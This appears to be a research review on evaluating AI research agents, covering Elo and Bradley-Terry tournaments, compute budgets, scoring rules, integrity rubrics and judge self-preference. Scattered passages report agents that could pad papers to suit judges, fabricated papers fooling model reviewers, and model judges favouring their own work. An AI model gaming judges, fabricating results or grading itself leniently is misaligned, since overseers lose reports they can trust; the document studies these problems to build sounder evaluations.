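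A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language. One agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a discussion among experts. Another reviews the hypotheses and discards those with obvious flaws. Each new hypothesis then enters the tournament with a rating of 1200.

A ranking agent runs the matches. To compare two highly ranked hypotheses, it simulates a scientific debate over several turns about which is more novel, more likely to be correct and easier to test, then picks a winner. It compares lower-ranked hypotheses in a single turn to save computing power. The agent prioritizes new and highly ranked hypotheses, and tends to pair similar ones.

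The results also influence what the system writes next. One agent combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses, and these new versions compete alongside the originals. Another summarises recurring criticisms from the debates and adds them to the other agents' instructions. At the end, the scientist receives a ranked list and decides which ideas to test, so the rating mainly guides where the system spends its effort.

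### Does a higher rating mean a better hypothesis?

Gottweis and colleagues checked the ratings against GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They gave the system each question as a research goal, grouped its answers into 50-point ranges of Elo rating, and calculated the share of correct answers in each group. Answers with higher ratings were correct more often on average. The top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions.

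This shows that the ratings carry some information about correctness, at least when a question has one known answer. The system's judgement looks much weaker on questions closer to real research. When the researchers asked it to rediscover hypotheses from 200 recent biology preprints, its ordinary review scores ranked a correct hypothesis above an incorrect one only about 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding lessons from earlier reviews and debates raised this to about 60%. These were review scores, not Elo ratings, but the result gives reason to doubt that the GPQA finding carries over to open questions.

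The ratings of the best hypotheses also rose as the system worked longer, on average across 203 research goals, most of them biomedical. On 15 biomedical problems, the system's hypotheses came to be rated above the "best guess" answers that experts had supplied. But the system rated its own work in both cases, and it had passed the judge's criticisms back to the agents that wrote the hypotheses, so later hypotheses may have suited the judge better without being better. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the rating has no independent ground truth.

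Human experts gave the co-scientist only weak support. On 11 of the problems, they ranked the outputs of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4 without knowing which system wrote each one. The co-scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would average 2.5. With 11 problems, the standard error under random ranking is about 0.34, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

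Laboratory tests are more convincing evidence that some of the hypotheses were good. Oncologists chose five existing drugs from the system's 30 top-ranked suggestions for treating acute myeloid leukaemia, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells. The system was also asked to propose drugs with no earlier evidence that they worked against this disease. Experts selected three of these, and one worked in several cell lines. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that such results support the limited claim that the system, with expert guidance, produced candidates that worked in cell cultures.

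The drug results do not show that the ratings predict success, because the drugs came from near the top of the ranking and lower-ranked ones might have done as well. A rediscovery test provides slightly better evidence, though from only one case. The system's top-ranked explanation of how certain genetic elements spread between bacteria matched a finding that researchers had not yet published. In machine learning, where experiments are cheaper, researchers could test both high-rated and low-rated ideas and see whether the high-rated ones work more often.

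### Fitting all the results at once

Elo updates ratings after every match, so the final ratings depend on the order of the matches. Suppose A and B both start at 1200 and play twice, with a step of 32. A wins first and moves to 1216, then B wins. A ends at about 1198.5 and B at about 1201.5, so B is ahead because its win came later.

The Bradley-Terry model avoids this by using all the results together. It gives each entry a strength π and assumes that

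P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. Setting π = 10^(*R*/400) makes the formula equivalent to Elo's and converts the strengths to Elo's scale. If A beats B in 15 of 20 matches, its estimated strength is three times B's, which puts it 400 × log₁₀(3) ≈ 191 points ahead.

That figure is less precise than it looks. For 15 wins in 20 matches, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate is about 51% to 91%, which corresponds to a lead of 6 to about 410 points. The model also needs an extra assumption when an entry wins every match, because otherwise the best estimate of that entry's rating is infinite.

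Elo is convenient for the co-scientist because new hypotheses keep arriving and each match requires only a small calculation. Bradley-Terry is the better choice for a fixed set of finished papers, when the ranking can wait for all the results.

### An early ranker for machine learning ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) built a pairwise ranker to select ideas for a study in which human experts compared AI and human proposals. They collected 1,200 ICLR 2024 submissions about language models, rewrote them as project proposals, and asked models which of two proposals came from an accepted submission. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 63.5% for Claude 3 Opus and 61.1% for GPT-4o. The models did poorly when asked to predict scores or decisions directly.

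The ranker then ran a Swiss tournament, in which each proposal is paired with others that have a similar number of wins. After five rounds on the ICLR papers, the top ten had an average human review score of 6.42, and the bottom ten had 4.69.

This success did not carry over to the new ideas in the study. Si and colleagues tested whether models could tell the quarter of ideas that human reviewers liked most from the quarter they liked least. The Claude ranker was right 53.3% of the time, barely better than guessing, and GPT-4o was right 45.0% of the time. When the models scored each idea separately, they were right 51.7% and 50.0% of the time, respectively, so comparing ideas had no clear benefit. The test included only about 70 ideas, which makes differences of a few points unreliable.

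Human reviewers agreed with each other only 56.1% of the time on the same measure, so the ideas were hard for anyone to rank. The models in this study are now old, and current ones may do better. Still, a ranker that works well on conference papers can fail on unfamiliar ideas that nobody has tested.

### AI-written papers against human ones

David Yanagizawa-Drott's Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich runs a tournament for complete papers. According to the lab's *Project APE*, the project uses Claude Code to produce economics papers about the effects of public policies. The agent proposes a question, downloads public data, analyses it and writes the paper. Between them, eleven models from seven providers rank ideas, review papers, check code and judge the tournament, and no model evaluates its own work.

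The AI papers compete against published articles from two leading journals, the *American Economic Review* and *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) reports that the judge at launch was Gemini 3 Flash, which compared each pair without being told which paper came from an AI system. The project also swaps the papers' positions. A catalogue entry titled *Project APE* names a different judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and says that the ratings use TrueSkill. TrueSkill tracks the uncertainty of each rating, so a paper's rating after two wins is less certain than one after fifty matches.

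Published papers give the ranking a reference point. An AI paper that regularly beat them would have passed a demanding test if the judges were reliable. But both judges are small, inexpensive models, so their reliability would need checking against economists' own choices.

Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) describes a second tournament in economics, from a study by Serafin Grundl, in which three models compared code and write-ups by AI agents and human researchers. All three models ranked Codex with GPT-5.4 first, followed by Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and finally the humans.

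Two of the three judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had also produced submissions. Judges favouring their own work can't explain the whole ranking, because Claude Opus 4.6 placed its own system behind both versions of Codex. But all three judges might prefer the way AI systems write. LitReview Arena gives reason to suspect this, because its uncalibrated model judge rated GPT-5.2's drafts 2,180 points above the human drafts that experts preferred. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means a human draft would win about once in 280,000 matches.

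In machine learning, tournaments also compare AI systems with each other. *EvoScientist* (2026) uses Gemini 3 Flash to compare research ideas for novelty, feasibility, relevance and clarity, judging every pair in both orders. It also describes Hypogenic, a platform where AI agents carry out the winning ideas from a weekly competition. If agents also carried out some of the losing ideas, the results would show whether the competition had picked well.

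### How tournaments go wrong

Elo and Bradley-Terry both place every entry on a single line from worst to best, but a judge's preferences may not fit on one. Suppose a judge prefers whichever paper is better on at least two of three qualities:

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | A | B | C |
| Soundness | B | C | A |
| Clarity | C | A | B |

Suppose paper A beats paper B on novelty and clarity, B beats paper C on novelty and soundness, and C beats A on soundness and clarity. If each pair meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry model assigns all three papers the same strength and gives each a 50% chance of winning any match, even though the judge would decide each pairing the same way every time.

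*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that models judging answers to ordinary instructions can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. These cycles make it risky to compare every system with one fixed opponent, because a different opponent can produce a different ranking. Rankings agreed better with human preferences when the researchers compared every system with every other in a round-robin and combined the results with a Bradley-Terry model.

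A major cause of the cycles was position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. Judging each pair in both orders reduced the cycles more than randomising the order did, at least for stronger judges. In 2,000 test matches, Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the second hypothesis when given a simple prompt, while the co-scientist's debate prompt almost eliminated this bias.

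Swapping the order of the papers does not correct for differences in length. A judge may mistake extra detail for better research, and a tournament would then reward agents for padding their papers. Si and colleagues reduced such differences by giving every proposal the same template and having a model rewrite them all in one style. In a small check, experts did no better than chance at telling the AI ideas from the human ones. Full papers are harder to standardize, because cutting text might remove evidence that the judge needs.

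A persuasive false paper is a more serious problem. Model reviewers accepted many of BadScientist's fabricated papers, and a judge that compares two papers without their files has no better way to tell which results are real. If the judge prefers a fabricated paper to a typical honest one 70% of the time, the fabricated paper's rating will settle about 147 Elo points higher, and extra matches will only make that wrong rating more certain. Organisers can reduce the risk by checking each paper against its code and logs before it enters.

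Finally, a tournament produces a winner even when every paper in it is bad. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of methods for evaluating computer-generated gestures, points out that a poor entry can decisively beat a very poor one. A tournament among ResearchArena's 117 papers would also have produced a winner, although its designers thought none was good enough for a leading conference. Ratings also depend on the other entries, so a high rating alone is weak evidence that a paper is good. Organisers can add papers of known quality, both published and rejected, to show roughly how good the winner is.

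## Finding open questions that fit an evaluation budget

However researchers plan to grade an agent, they need to give it an open question, or it could repeat a known answer. The question must also be small enough to investigate with a few GPUs in a few days. Few questions meet both conditions, and those that do can lose their value within months.

### Where the questions come from

Designers have drawn on five main sources.

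| Source | Could the model know the answer? | Expert time | Yield so far | How long a question stays fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop calls | Only if the agent picks a settled question | Little before the run | 201 topics from three years | Years, since a call contains no answer |
| Unpublished submissions | Unlikely | Days per question | 2 questions | Until the paper appears |
| Follow-up directions from authors | Unlikely | Several rounds of checking | 15 questions from 10 scientists | Until someone publishes an attempt |
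| Recent papers with the method removed | Yes, if its training data is recent enough | Mostly preparing code | 5 tasks from 1,387 papers | Until the next models arrive |
| Questions the agent picks | Only if it picks a settled question | None before the run, much after it | No fixed limit | Each run can produce new ones |

Tasks based on recent papers become outdated fastest because their answers are public from the start. Owen and Bye report that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both released before Epoch AI finished its write-up, showed signs of having memorised it. Astra searched the starting code for "SDPO". Epoch had blocked internet access, but that cannot remove what a model learned in training. ResearchGym's five papers date from 2025, so they are probably no safer from memorisation by the newest models, although its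 designers can replace them with later papers.

An unpublished submission is safer, but only until its authors publish it. The personas paper from the shadow evaluations went online after the runs ended, so an agent with web access could now look up the findings. Kirgis and colleagues mention a concurrent study in the natural sciences that used published papers and graders who had not written them. Such graders are easier to recruit, but the agent may already know the results because the papers are published.

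For *Into the Unknown*, scientists proposed follow-ups that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. Lee and colleagues therefore let the agents use the internet freely. They have since released the questions and the agents' papers and trajectories, which helps outsiders check the results, but a later agent could also read nine earlier attempts at every question.

Workshop calls and questions that agents pick themselves contain no answer to leak, but an agent may choose a question that earlier work has already settled. Experts then have to compare the paper with the literature after the run, and repeat this for every paper because each addresses a different question.

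The sources that best protect the answer tend to need the most expert time. Kirgis and colleagues say they studied only two papers because grading a shadow evaluation takes experts days. Lee and colleagues saved some time by having Claude Opus 5 draft the task descriptions and rubrics from the scientists' initial answers. The scientists then made 112 edits, about seven per question.

Garikaparthi and colleagues automated most of the paper selection for ResearchGym, but they checked by hand the details that GPT-5 had extracted from 100 papers. Their filters removed papers that had no public code or data, contained no experiments, or needed more than 24 GB of GPU memory. They kept about one in every 277 of the papers they started with.

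The 201 topics in *MLR-Bench* also overstate what that source can supply, since the designers ran experiments on only ten of them.

### What makes a question tractable

A question is tractable if nobody has settled it, the agent can answer it in either direction with the compute allowed, and other researchers would want to know the answer.

The second condition is the easiest to overlook. One question in *Into the Unknown* is why large colour differences look smaller than the sum of the small steps between them. The agent has to test whether the eye's separate types of cone cell explain this or a simpler overall scaling does. A good experiment could support either explanation, and either result would be informative.

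The TabPFN question in the shadow evaluations, by contrast, asked for an alarm that exploits the network's internals. A working alarm would have settled the question, but a few failed attempts could not, because there are always more signals to try. The agent was wrong to generalise from its failures, but the question made a convincing negative answer almost impossible within six days. Designers can avoid this problem by asking whether a particular signal helps, or by letting the agent report that it could not reach a conclusion.

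Designers mostly judge a question's importance indirectly. ResearchGym draws on papers that conferences had singled out for praise, and Lee and colleagues asked scientists for research directions that would merit publication if an agent carried them out well. Workshop calls are weaker evidence of importance, because a question on an important topic can still be trivial.

### Checking a question before the run

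Designers usually confirm that a question has no published answer by asking someone who works on the problem. A model could search far more papers, but its verdict may depend on how the designers ask. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has built a benchmark called Old Ideas, Novel Problems to test this. According to Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, small changes to the setup can produce very different verdicts on novelty. A model is therefore more useful for finding papers that might already contain the answer than for confirming that no answer has been published.

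Experts can also estimate the compute a question requires. In the shadow evaluations, researchers suggested how much an agent would need for one question from their own paper, and Lee and colleagues asked the scientist behind each paper what machine the follow-up required. These estimates may be too low, because an expert knows one way to reach an answer and may forget how much compute the failed attempts used. An agent starting from nothing will need compute for some failed attempts too.

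Pilot runs can reveal problems that experts do not foresee. Kirgis and colleagues first ran both their questions with Claude Opus 4.8 without reasoning. The agents skimmed the literature and returned unreadable papers within a few days, so the researchers turned reasoning on for the main runs. They had also tried GPT-5.3 Codex, but it could not use the scaffold effectively. These pilots improved the setup but did little to show whether the questions were answerable, because a pilot can fail due to a hard question, a weak model or a broken tool.

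A known solution gives better evidence. Putting the withheld method back, as ResearchGym did, proves that the environment allows at least one good answer. Epoch ran a similar check by giving an agent, Fable 5, the text of the SDPO paper. The agent still did not match the published result, so an agent that scores low in the main test may have had a good idea but been unable to carry it out. Neither check is possible for a question that nobody has answered.

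### A project that needs 120 GPU-hours

The compute needed for even a modest project adds up quickly. Suppose an agent has four hypotheses about why a new loss function helps with label noise. It tests each one by training a network with one ingredient of the method changed, on three datasets and with five random seeds. Each run takes two hours on one GPU:

4 hypotheses × 3 datasets × 5 seeds × 2 GPU-hours = 120 GPU-hours

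This leaves out the baseline. Training with the unchanged method on the same datasets and seeds takes another 15 runs, or 30 GPU-hours. If bugs force the agent to repeat one run in five, that adds 30 more GPU-hours, for a total of 180, or seven and a half days on a single GPU.

Two GPU-hours per run is also modest. When the personas agent repeated its main experiment on language models of several sizes, each seed took about 7 GPU-hours. At that rate, the 60 runs in the example would take 420 GPU-hours, not counting baselines.

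Now suppose the budget is 24 GPU-hours, the most that ResearchGym allows. The agent can complete 12 runs.

| Plan | Runs | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Four hypotheses, three datasets, one seed | 12 | The baseline and any estimate of random variation |
| Three hypotheses and a baseline, one dataset, three seeds | 12 | One hypothesis, two datasets and two seeds |
| One hypothesis and a baseline, two datasets, three seeds | 12 | Three hypotheses, one dataset and two seeds |
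| One hypothesis and a baseline, one dataset, five seeds | 10 | Three hypotheses and two datasets, but 4 GPU-hours remain for debugging |

The first plan looks the most complete in a results table but is the least informative, because the agent cannot tell a real effect from a lucky seed. The last plan can support a conclusion, but only about one hypothesis on one dataset.

Even that conclusion would be limited to fairly large effects. By the same rule of thumb as for planted effects, the agent could detect a difference of about 1.8σ with five runs of each method, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With the full project's 15 runs for each hypothesis across the three datasets, it could detect a difference of about 1.0σ if the effect is similar on all of them. The rule is slightly optimistic for so few runs, so the smaller plan probably requires a difference larger than 1.8σ.

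The agent could also shorten each run. All 60 runs would fit into 24 GPU-hours if each took 24 minutes, but that would require a smaller network or less data, and the answer might not hold at the original scale.

Another option is to screen the hypotheses first. One run for each hypothesis and one for the baseline would take 10 GPU-hours. The agent could then retest the most promising hypothesis against the baseline, with three new seeds each, in 12 more GPU-hours. The new seeds keep a lucky first result from inflating the final estimate. But the screen is unreliable. A hypothesis with a true advantage of 1σ over the other three will come first only about 55% of the time.

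Choosing experiments well therefore matters more when compute is scarce. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measures this skill on eight unpublished problems. The model decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, carries them out. The main score compares how much compute a human expert and the model need to do equally well:

compute multiplier = compute the expert needs / compute the model needs

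Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) relative to the best attempt at each problem from a group of 24 human experts. If that skill carried over to the label-noise project, the model's 24 GPU-hours would be equivalent to about 55, still less than half of the original 120.

### The budgets side by side

Some evaluations limit the agent's time or compute, while others limit neither and report what the agents used.

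| Evaluation | Machines for experiments | Limit, or what an attempt used |
|---|---|---|
| *MLR-Bench* | Four RTX 3090 GPUs | Average cost of $1.15 to $2.40 per paper |
| ResearchArena | One A6000 GPU, in fields that need one | Averages of 4.1 to 13.0 hours, depending on the agent |
| ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues | One GPU | 12 to 24 hours and $10 to $20 of model calls |
| FrontierML | H100 GPUs | 12 hours |
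| TasteVal, Sherburn | H100 GPUs | 40 GPU-hours or 120 hours of clock time, whichever ran out first |
| Shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues | Rented GPUs worth $500 or $100 | Six days and $3,000 of model calls |
| *Into the Unknown*, Lee and colleagues | Eight H200 GPUs for six questions, 32 virtual processors for nine | No time limit, average of 14.4 hours |
| InnovationEval, Owen and Bye | GPUs | 3,000 GPU-hours per agent |

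InnovationEval gave each agent 3,000 GPU-hours, 125 times as much as ResearchGym's longest runs. An evaluator could run the 120-hour project 25 times with the same GPU time.

Repeated tests multiply the compute needed. Testing five agents three times each on ten such projects, at 120 GPU-hours per attempt, would take 18,000 GPU-hours, compared with 3,600 if each attempt were limited to 24. Designers therefore have to choose between many small questions and a few larger ones.

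A short time limit can also end a run before the agent has done its best work. Agents needed more than 11 hours to reach their best performance on the 20 research tasks in *InnovatorBench*. With a six-hour limit, their scores would have reflected how quickly they got started.

### The bias towards small questions

These limits influence which questions designers choose. ResearchGym filtered out theory papers and papers that needed a large GPU. Lee and colleagues accepted only papers whose experiments were computational, so that an agent could do the follow-up with code alone. Such criteria will probably exclude questions about how a technique behaves in a very large model or how people respond to a system over several months.

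The conditions for tractability also conflict. If an important question can be settled on one GPU in a day, someone has probably settled it already. New models keep creating small questions that nobody has had time to study, but many of those that stay open do so because few people care about the answers.

This selection probably makes agents look better than they would on larger projects. An agent can recover from a bad choice by trying something else if each experiment takes an hour, but that is much harder if each takes a month. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 outperformed human experts on fixed problems with at most 40 GPU-hours of experiments. Sherburn considers these tasks representative of research at leading AI companies. That may be true of everyday decisions, but TasteVal doesn't test whether the advantage would last in a project a hundred times larger.

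A small budget can also make agents look worse. An agent with 24 GPU-hours may run one seed because it lacks the compute for five. If a reviewer then marks the experiment as underpowered, the mark partly reflects the budget. A human baseline like TasteVal's helps to separate the budget's effect from the agent's ability. Designers could also report how many questions they rejected only because they needed too much compute, so that readers can see how much of the field the evaluation leaves out.

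## Why one score is hard to build and hard to compare

Even when agents work on the same question with the same budget, someone has to combine several judgements about each paper to rank the papers. Suppose graders rate two papers from 1 to 10 on correctness, novelty and significance. Paper A is a careful study of a familiar problem, and paper B makes an exciting claim on weak evidence.

| Paper | Correctness | Novelty | Significance | Mean | Product | Minimum |
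|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 180 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 243 | 3 |

B wins on the mean and the product. A wins on the minimum, and also if the organisers reject every paper with a correctness score below 5. The ratings are the same in each case, so the winner depends on the rule.

### What each rule assumes

The mean weights every quality equally, so the nine points B gains on novelty and significance outweigh the six it loses on correctness. Equal weighting is hard to defend when the correctness score is very low, because a new and important claim has little value if it is probably false.

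With the product, proportional changes matter rather than point changes, so doubling one score makes up for halving another. Low scores therefore lower the result more than they would with a mean. If B's correctness fell from 3 to 2, its product would drop to 162, below A's 180, but its mean would still be higher than A's. The geometric mean in MLS-Bench works the same way. A product also needs a scale on which zero means the quality is absent, and a scale that starts at 1 has no zero.

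Taking the minimum treats a paper as only as good as its weakest quality. B's two 9s don't count, so B would tie with a paper that scored three 3s. Graders also have to compare unlike things, since A's lowest score is for significance and B's is for correctness.

A correctness threshold is closest to how scientists treat a false result, which they reject no matter how novel it is. But small grading errors near the threshold can change whether a paper passes. If a grader's scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, a paper that deserves 5.5 will fall below a threshold of 5 about 31% of the time.

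Graders asked for an overall score still have to weight the criteria, and they use their own weights. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier evidence that model-written reviews overemphasize technical validity and underemphasize novelty, compared with expert reviews. Replacing human graders with models can therefore change the weights even if the review form stays the same.

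### Performance and novelty in InnoGym

Evaluators can also leave the qualities separate. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, do this for performance and novelty on 18 tasks from past competitions and classic problems, such as packing circles into a square. They collected known solutions to each task and measured an agent's solution *s* in two ways. The performance gain is

G(*s*) = V(*s*) − V*

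where V(*s*) is the solution's score and V* is the best score among the known solutions. Novelty is the distance to the most similar known solution *h*:

N(*s*) = min D(*s*, *h*)

OpenAI's Codex summarises each solution, and GPT-5 rates how much two methods differ on six aspects. The distance D is the average of these ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. An invalid solution gets a novelty of zero, so an agent cannot earn credit for an original program that doesn't run.

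A solution with high gain and high novelty counts as a breakthrough. One that only matches the best known score can still count as an innovation if its method is very different. A solution that is novel but much worse than existing ones counts as a failed exploration.

Zhang and colleagues tested three scaffolds on ten of the tasks, all with the model DeepSeek-V3.1. Each scaffold had three runs of up to 12 hours per task, and the best valid run counted. No solution matched the best human one.

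| Scaffold | Tasks with a valid solution | Average shortfall, valid solutions only | Average shortfall, failures counted as 100% | Average novelty, valid solutions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAB | 7 of 10 | 45% | 62% | 56.6 |
| CodeAct | 6 of 10 | 69% | 81% | 54.9 |
| AIDE | 5 of 10 | 64% | 82% | 46.7 |

AIDE ranks ahead of CodeAct if only valid solutions count, but slightly behind if failures count too. The second difference is far from significant, so neither ranking is strong evidence of which is better. Still, the change in order shows that scoring even a single quality requires a rule for missing results.

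Combining performance and novelty into one score can rank a worse solution higher, as the circle-packing task shows. CodeAct came within 0.3% of the best known score with a novelty of 25, while MLAB fell 16% short with a novelty of 50. Anyone who needed a good packing would choose CodeAct's solution. But averaging novelty with performance, measured as a percentage of the best known score, puts MLAB ahead by 67 to 62.

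The researchers also tried instructing AIDE to be innovative on three tasks. Its performance fell slightly on all three, while its novelty rose on two and fell on the other. The paper concludes that exploration reduces performance, which is plausible, but three tasks are little evidence.

The novelty score is only as good as the set of known solutions, and each of the ten tested tasks had only two to five. An agent could get a high score for reinventing a method missing from the set. The check against human opinion covered only 11 cases. In each, people and the model compared two alternatives with an original solution, and in nine they agreed about which alternative, if either, was more novel.

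### Research ideas before and after the experiments

A quality can also change its meaning during a project. In a 2024 study, Si and colleagues asked 49 researchers to write ideas for new prompting methods, which are ways of wording a language model's instructions. Reviewers rated these ideas and AI-generated ones without knowing which were which, scoring each for novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall. The AI ideas scored significantly higher for novelty. They seemed slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to confirm this.

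*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether the better-rated ideas led to better research by recruiting 43 researchers to carry some of them out. The study randomly assigned each researcher a human or AI idea on a topic they had chosen. They could adjust the details of the experiments but not the core method. On average, they spent 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

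| Quality (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the experiments and lower on every measure afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, which is good evidence that they lost their lead. The evidence that the human ideas moved ahead is weaker. The human ideas were significantly ahead on most measures when the researchers counted all 181 reviews separately, but not when they counted each idea once. Counting each idea once is safer because several reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence.

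Much of the change in scores came from what reviewers learned from the experiments. Some had given high scores beforehand because they assumed the method would work. Afterwards they could see whether it did, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements. In six of the AI projects, the person carrying out the idea replaced a proposed human evaluation with an automatic one, which weakened the experiments. When the researchers left these six out, scores for the AI ideas still fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas.

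AI ideas scored about one point lower for novelty as finished papers than as proposals, although their core methods had not changed. Novelty scores for proposals and finished papers are therefore not comparable, even on the same scale and with similar reviewers.

The overall scores suggest that reviewers did not just average their other scores. After the experiments, each group's average overall score was lower than each of its averages for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and soundness, which no weighted average of those four could produce. Reviewers may have based the overall score mainly on a paper's worst fault, or they may have used the overall scale more strictly.

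The AI ideas came from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and all concerned prompting, so newer models or other subjects might give a different result. Regardless of which side's ideas scored higher, a score given before the experiments is a poor substitute for one given after, because the two were only weakly correlated in most cases.

### What changes besides the agent

Two evaluations may report different scores because of their judges rather than their agents, as the disagreement between MLR-Bench's two judges shows.

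The scaffold can matter as much. Most of the models in *Into the Unknown* ran in their own developer's scaffold, so its results compare complete products rather than models alone. InnoGym kept the model fixed, and the number of tasks with a valid solution still ranged from five to seven across scaffolds. A single setting can also improve one quality while worsening another. When Zhang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, AIDE's novelty on circle packing rose while its performance fell.

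Budgets also differ widely between benchmarks, and these differences are hard to correct for. In *Into the Unknown*, which had no time limit, the papers an agent spent longer on were not noticeably better than its other papers. But the agents chose when to stop and may have worked longer on harder questions, so the result does not show how halving their time would affect the papers.

If agents choose their own questions, the better researcher can get the lower score. Suppose agent X averages 8 on easy questions and 5 on hard ones, while agent Y averages 7 and 4. X is better at both. If X chooses two easy questions and eight hard ones, and Y does the opposite, their averages are

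X: (2 × 8 + 8 × 5) / 10 = 5.6

Y: (8 × 7 + 2 × 4) / 10 = 6.4

Si and colleagues generated an AI idea on each topic that a human participant chose. Without this matching, a difference in scores might only have shown that models and people tend to write about different subjects.

In a tournament, adding another paper can reverse the order of two papers even if neither has changed. Suppose A beats B in 60% of their matches. A third paper, C, then joins and beats A 70% of the time but loses to B 70% of the time. If every pair meets equally often, A now wins 45% of its matches and B wins 55%, so B moves ahead.

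Finally, novelty depends on when it is measured. InnoGym defines it as the distance to the closest known method. If that distance is 55 points for an agent's solution and someone then publishes a method only 20 points away, the solution's novelty drops to 20. New publications can lower an old solution's novelty but never raise it. The solution can also lose its performance gain when someone sets a new record. Scores therefore need a date, and agents tested later face a harder comparison.

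### A ranking that reverses

*Into the Unknown* reports two scores for its integrity rubric, and they rank agents in opposite orders. One is the share of individual items an agent passes, and the other is the share of the agent's papers that pass every item.

| Measure | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity items passed | 90.38% | 88.73% |
| Papers that pass at least 90% of integrity items | 60% | 60% |
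| Papers that pass every integrity item | 26.67% | 40% |

Claude Opus 5.5 passes slightly more items than GPT-5.6 Sol, the two tie at the 90% threshold, and GPT-5.6 Sol leads when a paper must pass every item. The ranking can change in this way if one agent's faults are spread across many papers and the other's are concentrated in a few. An agent that fails one item out of ten in every paper passes 90% of the items, but none of its papers pass every item. An agent that fails four items out of ten in half of its papers and none in the rest passes only 80% of the items, but half of its papers pass every item.

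The two models differ by two whole papers out of 15 (four against six), which could easily be due to chance, and by less than two percentage points on items. Neither ranking is good evidence that one model is more honest than the other.

Readers who want to trust a paper without checking it have reason to prefer the all-or-nothing rule, because one invented result can ruin a conclusion. But under this rule a paper fails if it misses any item, even if that item covers only a minor fault in record-keeping. Scoring by the share of items passed has a related weakness, because it counts a serious fabrication and a small omission equally.

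An all-or-nothing score also depends on the length of the rubric. If an agent passes each item 90% of the time and the failures are independent, 35% of its papers will pass a 10-item rubric, but only 12% will pass a 20-item one. Equally careful work could therefore have very different pass rates on two benchmarks.

The rule also makes a judge's inconsistency matter more. Lee and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade the same 52 papers four times. Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent on individual items, but it gave only 57.7% of the papers the same overall grade all four times, compared with 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra. One changed answer can alter the grade of an otherwise clean paper, but not that of a paper with several faults, which fails either way.

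### When the judge is also an entrant

GPT-6 Astra was both the benchmark's main judge and its top entrant, and its own papers passed 97.77% of the integrity items. The ranking would look the same whether GPT-6 Astra was the best agent or was lenient towards papers like its own.

Researchers can separate these explanations by keeping the work fixed and changing the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this with answers to medical questions, comparing the rank each model gave its own answer with the rank outside judges gave the same answer. Every model ranked itself more favourably than the others did. Even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements, ranked them higher than the rest of the panel did. Counting how often a judge picks its own answer would have missed Qwen's preference for its own answers, and would have made a good model look biased for choosing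 an answer that really was better.

For research papers, a simple version of this measure would be

self-preference = (*J*_own − *P*_own) − (*J*_other − *P*_other)

Here *J* is the average score from the model being checked, and *P* is the average from a panel of outside judges for the same papers. Suppose the model gives its own papers 8 and the panel gives them 7, while for other papers the averages are 6.5 and 6.2. The model's self-preference is (8 − 7) − (6.5 − 6.2) = 0.7 points. Subtracting the gap for other papers removes any general leniency in the model's scoring.

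Hiding the models' identities removed only about 8% of the bias in the medical study. A rubric may not solve the problem either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favoured their own output, even among texts that were equally predictable to the judge. The effect was clear on a coding benchmark but tiny on a health benchmark. On both, it grew with output length, which is a concern for judges that read whole papers.

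Evidence also suggests that some apparent self-preference is a response to style or quality. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged selections from a shared list of story constraints, which carried no trace of writing style. Without labels, the self-preference disappeared. With labels, judges raised their scores for selections marked as their own and lowered them for selections marked as another's, whether or not the label was true. Hiding authorship is therefore still worthwhile, but research papers have a style that judges may respond to, and an agent's code and logs can reveal which system produced them.

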